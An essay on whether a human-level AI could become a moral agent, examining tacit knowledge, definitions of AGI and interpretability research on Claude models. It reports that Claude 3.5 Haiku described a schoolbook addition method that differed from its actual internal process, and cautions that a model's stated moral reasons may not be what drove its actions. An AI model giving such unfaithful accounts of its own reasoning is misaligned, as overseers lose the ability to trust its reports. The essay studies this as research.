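# Could a Human-Level AI Learn to Be a Moral Agent? Explicit Knowledge, Creativity and Counterfactual Judgement

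## The two claims and how to judge them

Machine ethics is the study of whether machines can make moral decisions and how people might build machines that make them well. Its largest question is whether an AI with a person's intellectual abilities could learn to be a moral agent, meaning one who can act for moral reasons and whom others can hold responsible for doing so. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree, in large part about what a machine can know. Sceptics think a machine can only have knowledge that somebody could write down, and that moral judgement takes much more. Their opponents think a machine with all of a person's abilities would have whatever lets a child learn to treat other people decently, and so could learn it too.

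Both positions are easier to judge when set out as premises. The sceptical one, the argument from unstated knowledge, goes like this:

1. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people do, can hold only explicit knowledge.
2. Moral judgement requires knowledge that is not explicit.
3. Therefore an AGI cannot learn moral judgement.

The hopeful one, the argument from human-level ability, goes like this:

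1. An AI with human-level intelligence has every cognitive ability of a normal adult. So it is creative, and it is capable of counterfactual judgement: it can judge what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.
2. Anyone who is creative and capable of counterfactual judgement can learn morality, given suitable experience.
3. Therefore an AI with human-level intelligence could learn morality.

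Each conclusion follows from its premises, and the two are compatible, though this is less obvious. One AI might do most of people's intellectual work using only explicit knowledge and be unable to learn morality for that reason, while another, with the full set of human abilities, could learn it. The two sides contradict each other only about a machine that fits both descriptions.

The word "can" in the sceptic's opening premise also matters. A newborn child holds almost no moral knowledge of any kind, yet learns it. So showing that a present AI holds only explicit knowledge would not prove that it could never hold any other kind, which is what the sceptic has to show. The hopeful argument's opening premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the claim that creativity and counterfactual judgement are enough. That claim is open to doubt, because a novelist may be very inventive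 and quick to see how things might have gone otherwise, and still treat everyone around him badly.

A recent version of the sceptic's case comes from the computer scientist Peter Denning. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of his book *Turing's Mistake*, lists five domains of knowledge that he thinks "elude machine learning": common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, skills of performance, and social and historical culture. Moral judgement is not on the list, but it plainly draws on several of these domains. Denning himself, though, concludes that AI will not reach the human level. If he is right, the reasoning in the argument from human-level ability is not refuted, but the argument would never apply to anything.

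On the other side, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden suggests in *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?* that a human-level AGI could learn to be "moral" (her quotation marks) much as an infant or a dog learns to be well behaved, or an older child to be considerate. She traces human freedom to mental resources including planning, ranking preferences and counterfactual reasoning, and holds that a human-level AGI would have them all. Her list does not include creativity, which the physicist David Deutsch puts at the centre of general intelligence. Boden's support is also cautious. She thinks it makes sense to describe the machine as choosing freely or under constraint only if it has motives that matter to it, and she calls that "if" a very big one.

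### Explicit and tacit knowledge, rules and training

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that its holder can put into words, formulas or rules. Someone who knows that the last bus leaves at 11.40 can pass that knowledge on to a stranger simply by saying it. Tacit knowledge guides what its holder does, but the holder cannot fully state it. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowded station, but they cannot explain how in terms that would let a stranger do the same. The philosopher Michael Polanyi named this kind of knowledge, and Hubert Dreyfus later used the idea to criticise the AI of his day. Moral knowledge seems similar. A person who can tell whether a joke at a funeral will comfort or hurt the family seldom has a rule for it.

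Whether morality is codifiable is a separate question from whether moral knowledge is tacit. Morality is codifiable if some finite set of written rules would give the right answer in every case. A judge might be able to state her reasons fully for each decision even if no finite list of rules would settle all future decisions. Morality would then be uncodifiable, though none of her knowledge would be tacit.

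How far the sceptic's opening premise holds depends on how the machine gets its knowledge. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide whether the front desk may tell a caller which ward a patient is in. Programmers could write the rules one by one: if the caller is on the patient's list of contacts, answer; if the caller is a police officer with a warrant, answer; otherwise refuse. Somebody must first put into words everything such a program knows. If an estranged and violent husband is still on the list, the program will tell him the ward unless a programmer has foreseen this case and written a rule for it. The most determined attempt to foresee everything was Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Denning reports that after forty years it held 25 million entries and still did not amount to common sense.

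A neural network begins without any rules about callers. It is a very long formula that turns an input (here, a description of the call) into an output (answer or refuse), using a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Its makers feed it a past call, compare its output with an experienced receptionist's decision, and calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would have brought the output closer to that decision. They then adjust every weight slightly in the better direction, and repeat the process with a huge number of calls. Denning and Lewis's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* likewise describes machine learning as programs that develop their function from many examples rather than from programmers' rules. If the receptionist's wariness of certain husbands affected her decisions, the network may learn the same pattern, and nobody will be able to point to a line of code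 that causes it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and to act.

The knowledge in such a network is explicit in the sense that every weight is a number an engineer can print out and copy. But a printout of the weights is not a statement of how to handle difficult callers. Denning's case rests on what he calls the representation problem. A computer can only work on data and instructions that someone has encoded in physical form, and tacit knowledge, he argues, resists encoding. It does resist encoding by a person who must first put it into words, but training a network doesn't require anyone to do that. Denning himself grants that neural networks will form tacit knowledge of their own that humans cannot understand.

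By his own account, the premise that an AGI can hold only explicit knowledge is too strong. The sceptic does better to claim that a machine cannot acquire the human tacit knowledge on which moral judgement depends. This claim is narrower and much harder to refute, since a network's tacit knowledge of chess positions or protein shapes is not evidence against it.

### What "AGI" commits anyone to

The sceptic's argument is about AGI and the hopeful one is about human-level intelligence, but writers often use the two terms interchangeably. This confusion dates back to the first use of "AGI". According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and are usable wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. That description covers what is inside the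 machine as well as what it can do. Many later definitions cover only what it can do. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the assumptions behind such definitions, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, also focuses on what a system can accomplish, not how.

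Whether current AI counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition chosen. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports the view of four academics in San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. They require breadth across domains and real strength within them, but not a body, perfection or a human-like architecture. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for this with adapted versions of the test batteries that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57 per cent and GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are a year old and newer systems have overtaken both models,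 but the disagreement is about which standard to apply, not about the models themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues define what they call "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", but their definition is weaker than the one in the hopeful argument, which includes every cognitive ability of a normal adult. Their ten domains range from general knowledge to reaction speed. They list working out what other people believe and want under reasoning, and cognitive empathy under common sense. They do not list moral reasoning, so an AI could score 100 per cent without being asked a moral question.

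### Boyles's argument from definition

In *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents*, Boyles (2018) argues that the meanings of the words settle the whole matter. He reasons that people expect an AGI to be intelligent in "most, if not all, aspects of human cognition", and that the ability to reason about moral issues is one of the central ones. AGIs should therefore have it too, and would be artificial moral agents, by which he means artificial systems capable of moral reasoning, judgement and decision-making.

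The argument depends on how we read "most, if not all" in the definition of AGI. If an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of a person, and moral reasoning is one of them, then the conclusion follows without any test. But the definition only determines which machines count as AGIs. If engineers built a machine that surpassed every human at science, law and engineering but had no grasp of right and wrong, a reader who follows Boyles could only reply that it is not an AGI, which would be little comfort to anyone who had to deal with it.

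If an AGI needs only most of the abilities, the conclusion does not follow, because moral reasoning may be one of those it lacks. Boyles calls moral reasoning central, and the conclusion might follow if "central" meant that nothing could have most of the other abilities without it. But that would be a claim about how minds work, which needs evidence and can't be established by definition. The published definitions offer little support for it. In the DeepMind taxonomy of ten faculties, the closest ability to moral reasoning is understanding social norms and acting according to them, and the same group of social skills includes deception, with a note that it could count as harmful.

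None of this shows that an AGI in the task sense would lack moral judgement. Much of the work people do has a moral part that is hard to separate from the rest. A ward manager drawing up the Christmas rota has to be fair, and a machine that could not tell a fair rota from an unfair one would do the job badly. An AI able to do most intellectual tasks might therefore need to produce morally acceptable results in many of them. It is an open question whether it could do so without anything that counts as moral judgement, and a task-based definition deliberately leaves that question open.

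Most of Boyles's paper is about the danger that advanced AI will have values unlike ours, and he urges philosophers to help prevent it, so he doesn't seem to think the definition has made the future safe. This is consistent, because an agent may be able to reason about morality and still want something else entirely. The general form of this possibility is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. So even where the argument from definition works, it shows only that an AI would be able to reason about morality.

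### Moor's four grades

The term "moral agent" needs the same care as "AGI". In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four grades. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions do good or harm, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify what matters ethically in many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable course of action when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Moor's prime example is a normal adult human. He thought robots that are full ethical agents were unlikely in the foreseeable future, if ever, and recommended that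 machine ethics aim for explicit ethical agents.

Moor's term "explicit" has little to do with explicit knowledge. He allows that a machine might reach the explicit grade through a large hand-written program or by training a neural network, and a network's knowledge may not be something anyone can state. He also answers those who think ethics would need an algorithm. If no algorithm settles every case, he points out, people still act ethically without one, and a robot might have an equivalent of whatever procedure they use instead. So even if ethics cannot be codified, the sceptic has to explain why a machine could not have an equivalent of the human procedure.

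The objection Moor took most seriously was that computers lack common sense. That objection is weaker now, because Hendrycks and colleagues gave even GPT-4, a model from 2023, full marks for common-sense knowledge, at least as far as questions and answers can measure it. Denning still counts common sense among the things machines cannot learn, but the failure of Cyc is evidence about writing common sense down by hand and only weak evidence about training.

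Moor's way of testing a machine is more worrying. Because people disagree about ethics, he would judge a robot mainly by the justifications it gives, and consider it competent if they are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. A kind and tactful grandmother who is very bad at explaining herself would do poorly on this test, because much of what she knows is tacit. A language model trained on a library of moral philosophy might do very well, even if the reasons it gave had no part in what it did. The test rewards explicit knowledge, which the sceptic already accepts that machines can have.

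### Being able to learn, having learned, and acting

People who ask whether an AI "could be moral" may be asking any of three questions: whether it could learn to be a moral agent through suitable training or experience, whether it has already learned, and whether it acts on what it has learned. A baby has the capacity to learn moral agency but hasn't learned it yet. A man who finds a wallet, knows he should hand it in, and keeps the cash has learned but fails to act on it. The ill-behaved novelist may be like this man, so he is not yet a counterexample to the hopeful argument. A counterexample would have to be someone with the novelist's gifts who could not have learned to be a moral agent, however he had been raised.

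People easily mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about another. A present-day language model that gives appalling moral advice has failed to learn something, but its failure is very little evidence about what a successor could learn. Even if a model gives excellent advice, nobody yet knows how it would act if given control of a company's bank account. Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction for AI in general, separating a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it will tend to do), and their taxonomy measures only capabilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of rival AGI definitions, finds a similar gap in the definition based on psychological tests, which does not settle whether performance on request is enough. That hardly matters for arithmetic, but a moral agent has to notice that a situation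 requires a response without being asked.

"Having learned" is also ambiguous between moral performance and moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate answers or acts for whatever reason, while moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Boden's comparison moves from performance to competence within a sentence, from a dog that stays off the sofa to avoid a scolding to a considerate child who keeps quiet because her father is asleep. Moor has the same contrast in mind when he speaks of acting from ethical principles and not merely according to them. A machine that had learned only the way the dog learns would pass many tests, but the results would not help settle whether a machine can be a moral agent.

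Judging between the two arguments therefore means answering six questions, each of which leans on the ones before it:

1. Can a machine acquire knowledge that people cannot state, including whatever they owe to having bodies and growing up among others?
2. Can a machine be creative, and what would count as evidence that it was?
3. Can it judge what would have happened otherwise in a particular case, as opposed to repeating what people usually say about such cases?
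4. Do those abilities, together with moral teaching, produce moral competence or only moral performance?
5. Would a machine that knew what was right be moved to do it?
6. If it were, would others be justified in holding it responsible?

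## Knowledge that cannot be stated

The sceptic's argument about machines began as an argument about people. In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that to do something intelligently is to consult a rule first and then obey it. He thought this could not be true of anyone, because it leads to a regress:

1. Suppose every intelligent act must begin with the agent considering a suitable rule.
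2. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. They may pick the wrong rule, or pick the right one and misjudge what it requires.
3. So to consider a rule intelligently, the agent must first consider a further rule about how to choose and apply rules.
4. That rule needs another, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true, and that no number of known truths amounts to a skill. He adapted a story by Lewis Carroll to make the point. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument and understands the conclusion, but cannot see that the conclusion follows from the premises. His teacher offers him an extra rule that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that too, but still cannot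 see that the conclusion follows. More rules won't help him, because he lacks the ability to use them.

Computers escape this regress. A processor that receives an instruction to add two numbers does not look up a rule for adding, because its designers wired it to add. The regress alone therefore does not show that machines lack skill, but it does show how much work a programmer takes on with a rule like "never tell a dangerous caller which ward a patient is in". The rule is useful only to someone who can already tell which callers are dangerous, so the programmer must also spell out how to tell, and keep defining terms until each one refers to something the machine can detect without judgement.

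Michael Polanyi's work suggests that attempts to put knowledge into words will often fail. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of the Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness assembles a suspect's face for the police. The witness could not have described the face, and the kit works only because she can match each drawing against what she remembers. As Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell." He also pointed out that a pianist who attends to his fingers begins to falter, so trying to make a skill explicit can spoil it.

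But the Identikit also counts against the sceptic. The witness conveys the face by choosing features, and each choice carries information that she could not have put into a sentence. A network that learns from an experienced receptionist's decisions gets its information in much the same way. Polanyi himself held that an art nobody can specify in detail passes from master to apprentice by example. If he is right, people may be able to pass on knowledge that they cannot state.

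Hubert Dreyfus turned these ideas against AI. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he attacked what he called the epistemological assumption, that everything people do in an orderly way can be written as rules that would let a machine do the same. He thought this confused the claim that rules can describe what a person does with the claim that the person does it by following those rules. A cyclist keeps her balance by steering along a series of curves, and a physicist can write a formula relating the sharpness of each curve to her speed. The formula describes her riding correctly, but she does not use it, and learning it would not have kept her upright as a child. Dreyfus added that everyday rules hold only "other things being equal", and that people recognise when things are not equal without a list of exceptions.

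This was a very strong case against hand-written programs, which contain only what somebody managed to state. Faster computers and bigger memories do not supply the missing knowledge, as the history of Cyc suggests. But the case depends on the programmer's need to state things, and Dreyfus saw that neural networks had removed this need. In the 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that a network can learn a skill without anyone having a theory of it. He now worried that a network would generalise from its examples in ways no human would, unless it had a body, needs and feelings like a person's. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland and the sociologist Harry Collins have since made related objections, based on what people get from their bodies and communities. All of these objections differ from the argument about formalisation, and a network's success at learning what nobody can state does not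 answer them.

### Is skill knowledge of facts?

Sceptics could use Ryle's distinction to argue that machines cannot have skills, because machines store facts and skill is not knowledge of facts. In "Knowing How" (2001) the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that skill is knowledge of facts. They noted that "she knows how to calm him" has the same grammar as "she knows where to find him" and "she knows when to call him", which plainly report knowledge of facts. To know where to find him is to know, of some place, that he can be found there. Similarly, on their account, to know how to calm him is to know, of some way of acting, that it is a way for her to calm him.

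An obvious difficulty is that a visitor who watches a nurse calm a frightened patient may know that what he is watching is a way to do it, and still have no idea how to do it himself. Stanley and Williamson reply that the nurse thinks of the method in a practical way and the visitor does not. Critics complain that a "practical way of thinking" is just another name for the ability. The complaint has some force, since Stanley and Williamson say little about practical thinking beyond comparing it to the special way each person thinks of himself as "I".

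Their answer to the regress is more convincing. They reject its first step, using an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. Someone leaving a room uses his knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without considering that fact or any other. If people can act on a fact without first considering it, the regress never starts.

The reply removes the short cut, because a machine that held only facts could still have skills. But it does not make skills any easier to write down. What the nurse knows may be the fact that *this* is the way to calm him, where "this" refers to something she can do but cannot describe. So knowledge of a fact can be tacit. The sceptic does not gain much if Ryle was right, either, because then intelligent action rests on abilities that nobody consults, and a processor's ability to add is at least something of that kind. Either way, the sceptic needs a premise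 about what somebody can put into words, and the distinction between skills and facts does not supply one.

### Three things "explicit" can mean

The sceptic's opening premise is that an AGI can hold only explicit knowledge. This could mean that its builders can state what it knows, that the AGI itself can state it, or only that the AGI stores it as numbers that somebody can read.

Nobody needs to tell these meanings apart for a hand-written program, because the programmer can state the rule about callers with warrants, the program can print it, and anyone can inspect it in a file. The philosopher Céline Budding writes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that an observer with enough training can read the rules of systems like Cyc from the source code or the database. The distinction matters for a neural network. Its engineers can print every weight, but reading the weights does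 not tell them what the network has learned, because a single weight usually has a small part in many different tasks. The network can't output its weights either. A language model can state many things, including the capital of France and the rules of chess, but researchers have to find out case by case whether it can state what guides it in a given task.

The weights are explicit only in that they can be read as numbers, which does not help the sceptic. If a scanner measured the strength of every connection in a nurse's brain and printed the results, nobody would say that her tact had become explicit, and a student who memorised the printout would be no better at talking to the bereaved. If readable numbers were enough, the nurse's knowledge would be explicit too, and the sceptic's second premise, that moral judgement requires knowledge that is not explicit, would be false of human beings.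 That premise is plausible only if "explicit" means that somebody can state the knowledge. For the conclusion to follow, the word must have the same meaning in the first premise, so that premise amounts to the claim that an AGI could never know anything that neither it nor its makers can state. The fact that the weights are numbers does not support that claim.

A computer's chip only follows stated instructions, whatever the computer has learned, and a sceptic might answer that the computer does nothing else. But the instructions for running a network are mostly to multiply and add, and nearly the same ones run a network that recognises faces and a network that plays chess, so they cannot be the knowledge in either network. Dreyfus, himself a sceptic, provides a good reply. His example of the cyclist shows that an exact description of the process that produces a skill need not state the knowledge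 in it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn of a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that predicting words is all a language model does because developers train it to predict the next word.

### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example of a machine with knowledge it cannot state. The paper comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, and studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. The model's components are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This network has 30 million components called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden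 Gate Bridge or a number ending in 6. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. The first estimates the total. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a total near 92. The second path works out the exact last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised table, and it feeds a feature for a total ending in 5. The model then combines the two results, a total near 92 and a last digit of 5, and answers 95.

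The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. The researchers traced the model's workings in this conversation too, and found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training kept the changes to its weights that produced right answers.

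The model also uses this knowledge outside arithmetic problems. The table-entry feature for 6 and 9 activates in astronomical records, where an observation that began at minute 6 lasts about 39 minutes, so the next figure should be 45. The model also uses the feature to work out years in academic references. The journal *Polymer* dates from about 1960, and its volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model gave 1998 instead.

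This knowledge guides what the machine does, though no programmer wrote it and the machine did not state it when asked. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the cases they publish are the successes, and that the readable network imitates the real one imperfectly. They offer their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common they are. But one good example is enough to refute the premise that machines can hold *only* explicit knowledge. Haiku is not an AGI, but it would be strange if a far more capable system of the same kind could hold no tacit knowledge when Haiku does.

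The example gives the sceptic's opponents only limited support. Addition can be codified, since a page of rules gives the right answer to every sum. The model's method is tacit only because the model cannot report it, and Lindsey and colleagues have described it quite well. Nobody has written a page of rules that captures what a person knows when she sees that a joke will hurt a grieving family. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model's failure to describe its method is permanent, either. A developer could train a model to describe its own arithmetic correctly, which would make its method partly explicit without changing it.

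### Davies's conditions and Budding's reply

Some sceptics will deny that what the network has is knowledge. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without knowing it, and a network might conform to the rules of addition in much the same way. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears, but they may fit a rule about slit and round pupils equally well, so they don't show which rule, if either, the network is using. Budding describes a real network that recognised horses very reliably because all the horse pictures in its training set carried the same watermark. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same problem against Noam Chomsky, who credited human speakers with unconscious knowledge of grammar. Quine objected that many sets of rules fit the same speech, and asked what could make one of them the set that a speaker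 really follows.

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed an answer, which Budding sets out. Tacit knowledge of a rule, on his account, is more than conformity and less than having the rule written down inside. A system has it only if it meets three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism inside the system produces all of them.
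- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs in such a group share some physical property that engages the mechanism. (Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.)

Budding illustrates them with a toy network that takes phrases about tourist sights and answers "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have memorised each phrase about the Eiffel Tower separately, or it might run all of them through one mechanism. Both designs could give the same answers, but an experimenter can tell them apart by damaging part of the network. Damage to a shared mechanism changes the answer to every phrase about the tower, while damage to one memorised pair changes the answer to only one phrase. This also answers Quine, because the rule a system follows is the one that matches its internal causes, and an experimenter can find those causes by interfering with them.

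Davies denied that the usual kind of neural network could meet the third condition. Such a network represents each input as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern changes with the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs a little from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may have no property in common that would engage the same mechanism. Davies thought that without such a common property there is no causal systematicity, which tacit knowledge requires.

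Budding thinks Davies asked for too much. Modern language models turn each word into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with many dimensions, and words with similar meanings end up near each other. In her view, the two patterns for "coffee" can fill the role Davies gave to an identical property if they are close enough for the network to treat them alike. As evidence that networks do treat such patterns alike, she cites experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They scrambled the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the Eiffel Tower's location, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Next they edited the model at one of those places so that it associated the tower with Rome. The model then gave Rome for the original sentence and for paraphrases that were not used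 in the edit, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same.

The argument is good, but closeness is a matter of degree and does not guarantee that two inputs will take the same route. The case therefore depends mostly on the editing experiments, and Budding calls their evidence preliminary. Some edits did not change the model's answers to paraphrases, or also changed its answers about unrelated facts. A later study found that edits made elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so it is uncertain where the fact was stored. However, findings about grammar support Budding's case. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, it became worse at choosing "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". So the model had been using that information, not merely containing it.

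The Eiffel Tower is still an awkward example of tacit knowledge, because a language model can say where it is. Davies's conditions rule out mere conformity, but they don't require that the holder be unable to state what it knows. The addition features are a better example. One of them helps to produce answers in sums, star tables and references, and replacing it changes the answer in the predicted way, yet the model gave a different account of its method. The features can also serve more than one purpose. Given (4 + 5) × 3, Haiku uses its features for 4 + 5 as a step towards 27, while on other occasions the same features lead it to answer 9. They therefore don't fit the philosopher Gareth Evans's doubt about calling such states knowledge, which was that a belief can serve many purposes and a tacit state usually serves only one.

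### What a model can put into words

If a machine's knowledge is partly tacit, it would help to know where the boundary between its tacit and explicit knowledge lies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, is the most thorough attempt to find that boundary. It mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method needs a little mathematics. A language model passes a text through a stack of layers. For each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and alters, and the last version of the list determines the next word. Write *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) for the list at layer *ℓ* and position *t*. A small nudge to this list causes small changes in the final lists at the same position and at later ones, and the derivatives ∂*h*(final, *t′*)/∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*) measure how large those changes are.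 Gurnee and colleagues averaged these derivatives over a thousand passages of text:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*)/∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), over all passages and all positions with *t′* ≥ *t*

Combining *J*(*ℓ*) with the table the model uses to score possible next words gives a pattern for each word in the vocabulary. Adding the pattern for "spider" to the list makes the model, on average, more likely to say "spider" now or later. The averaging is essential because many things might lead to the word "spider" in any one passage. A pattern that makes the word more likely across a thousand unrelated passages is more like having spiders in mind and being able to say so. The tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives.

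The researchers tested this by swapping patterns. The model had to think of a sport and then name it, and just before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby one and changed nothing else, the model named rugby. They also split the model's full representation of various concepts into the part that the word patterns could express and the rest. The expressible part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

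Some of the model's unspoken reasoning also takes place in the expressible part. To complete "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that does not appear in the sentence. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the expressible part changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap worked in 70 per cent of 50 similar questions.

An experiment about line lengths bears most directly on tacit knowledge. The researchers gave the model passages whose lines all broke at about the same width and asked it to continue them. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, which required keeping track of how many characters each line held. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear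 in the lens. The model answered 46, and under the same swap it answered 65. The results were similar across eleven passages. So the model used the count without being ready to report it, and made it reportable when asked.

Whether a piece of knowledge is tacit can therefore depend on what the model is doing at the time. This case differs from the addition, though, because the model reported a result, the length of the line, and did not explain how it had counted. Another experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5, suggests that models can access results more easily than methods. As the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, but nothing about how it did each step. Similarly, most adults can say that 6 and 9 make 15 but do not know how the 15 comes to mind.

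When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word patterns throughout the middle layers, the model could still classify texts by mood and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its score on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step fell nearly to zero. Much of what a language model does evidently doesn't depend on anything it is ready to put into words. It is not always obvious which tasks do, and the researchers admit that they cannot predict this for a new task.

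What a model can say also affects what it does. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on what it would say about ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although it had never been directly trained to do so. Suppressing the patterns that the training had created in the model largely undid the improvement. Learning to cite the rules changed the model's conduct in this case, although Ryle was right that citing a rule is not the same as acting well.

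The makers of the lens list its faults. It can identify only ideas that a single word or piece of a word can name, it shows which ideas are present but not how they are connected, and some of its readings make no sense. If an idea doesn't appear in the lens, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model could not report it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe the paper as inspired by the theory of a global workspace in the human brain, and say it changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

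### Asking the machine

Asking a machine how it did something and comparing its answer with what it really did is, on its own, a poor test for tacit knowledge. It can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Haiku's false report shows only that it did not describe the paths inside it when asked. It may have taken "how did you get that?" as a request for the standard method. A model that had simply memorised that 36 + 59 is 95 would probably have given the same answer about carrying the 1, even though it had no hidden method to be wrong about. The evidence that Haiku has tacit knowledge comes from the paths themselves and from what happened when the researchers interfered with them.

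A fluent and correct answer proves just as little. If Haiku had carried the 1, its explanation would have been true, but it would still have come from training text that explains how to add. People do this too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. Asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases fall back on common ideas about why people choose things. So a machine's failure to explain itself correctly does not set it apart from people.

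A better check is to change what is inside the model, keep the text it reads the same, and see whether its report changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that somebody might have planted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. When they had added the pattern for "lightning" while it read the question, it reported lightning, and it named the planted idea in most of their trials. It can't have copied the answer from its training text or the question, since neither had changed. When they switched off the small group of components that pass such patterns from one part of the text to another, the rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of components at random did not lower it.

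That is good evidence that some of a model's reports about itself depend on what is going on inside it. But it covers only single ideas that the model can name in a word, not how the model reached a decision. This limit will matter to anyone who looks for moral knowledge inside a network, because people have written even more about right and wrong than about carrying the 1. If a model refuses to tell a violent husband which ward his wife is in and somebody asks why, it can draw on many good reasons from that writing. All of them could be sound even if none of them affected the refusal.

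## Knowledge from a body and a community

A sceptic can accept that networks have tacit knowledge and still think it is the wrong kind. A good hospital receptionist has probably been a worried relative herself. She has watched people's faces fall when she was too blunt, and she grew up among people who told her off when she was unkind. A network that learns from her decisions has none of this behind it. The revised sceptical argument goes like this:

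1. Moral judgement requires tacit knowledge that people get from living in a human body and a human community.
2. Nothing can get that knowledge without such a life.
3. A trained machine does not have such a life.
4. Therefore a trained machine cannot learn moral judgement.

Step 1 is plausible. Step 2 is a much stronger claim, because the way people get some knowledge may not be the only way to get it. Sailors learned the shape of a coastline by sailing along it, but people can now learn it from a satellite photograph. The sceptic has to explain why moral knowledge is different.

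### Being in the world

In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland (2020) argues that computers lack human-like intelligence because they "are not in the world". They do not grow up, belong to a culture or act on things, and he thinks they will not have such intelligence until they do. He accepts that neural networks can handle some tacit knowledge. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, learned to judge positions that expert players could often describe only as having "good shape". But Fjelland thinks this works only in an idealised world. Go is an example, since nothing off the board affects which move is best.

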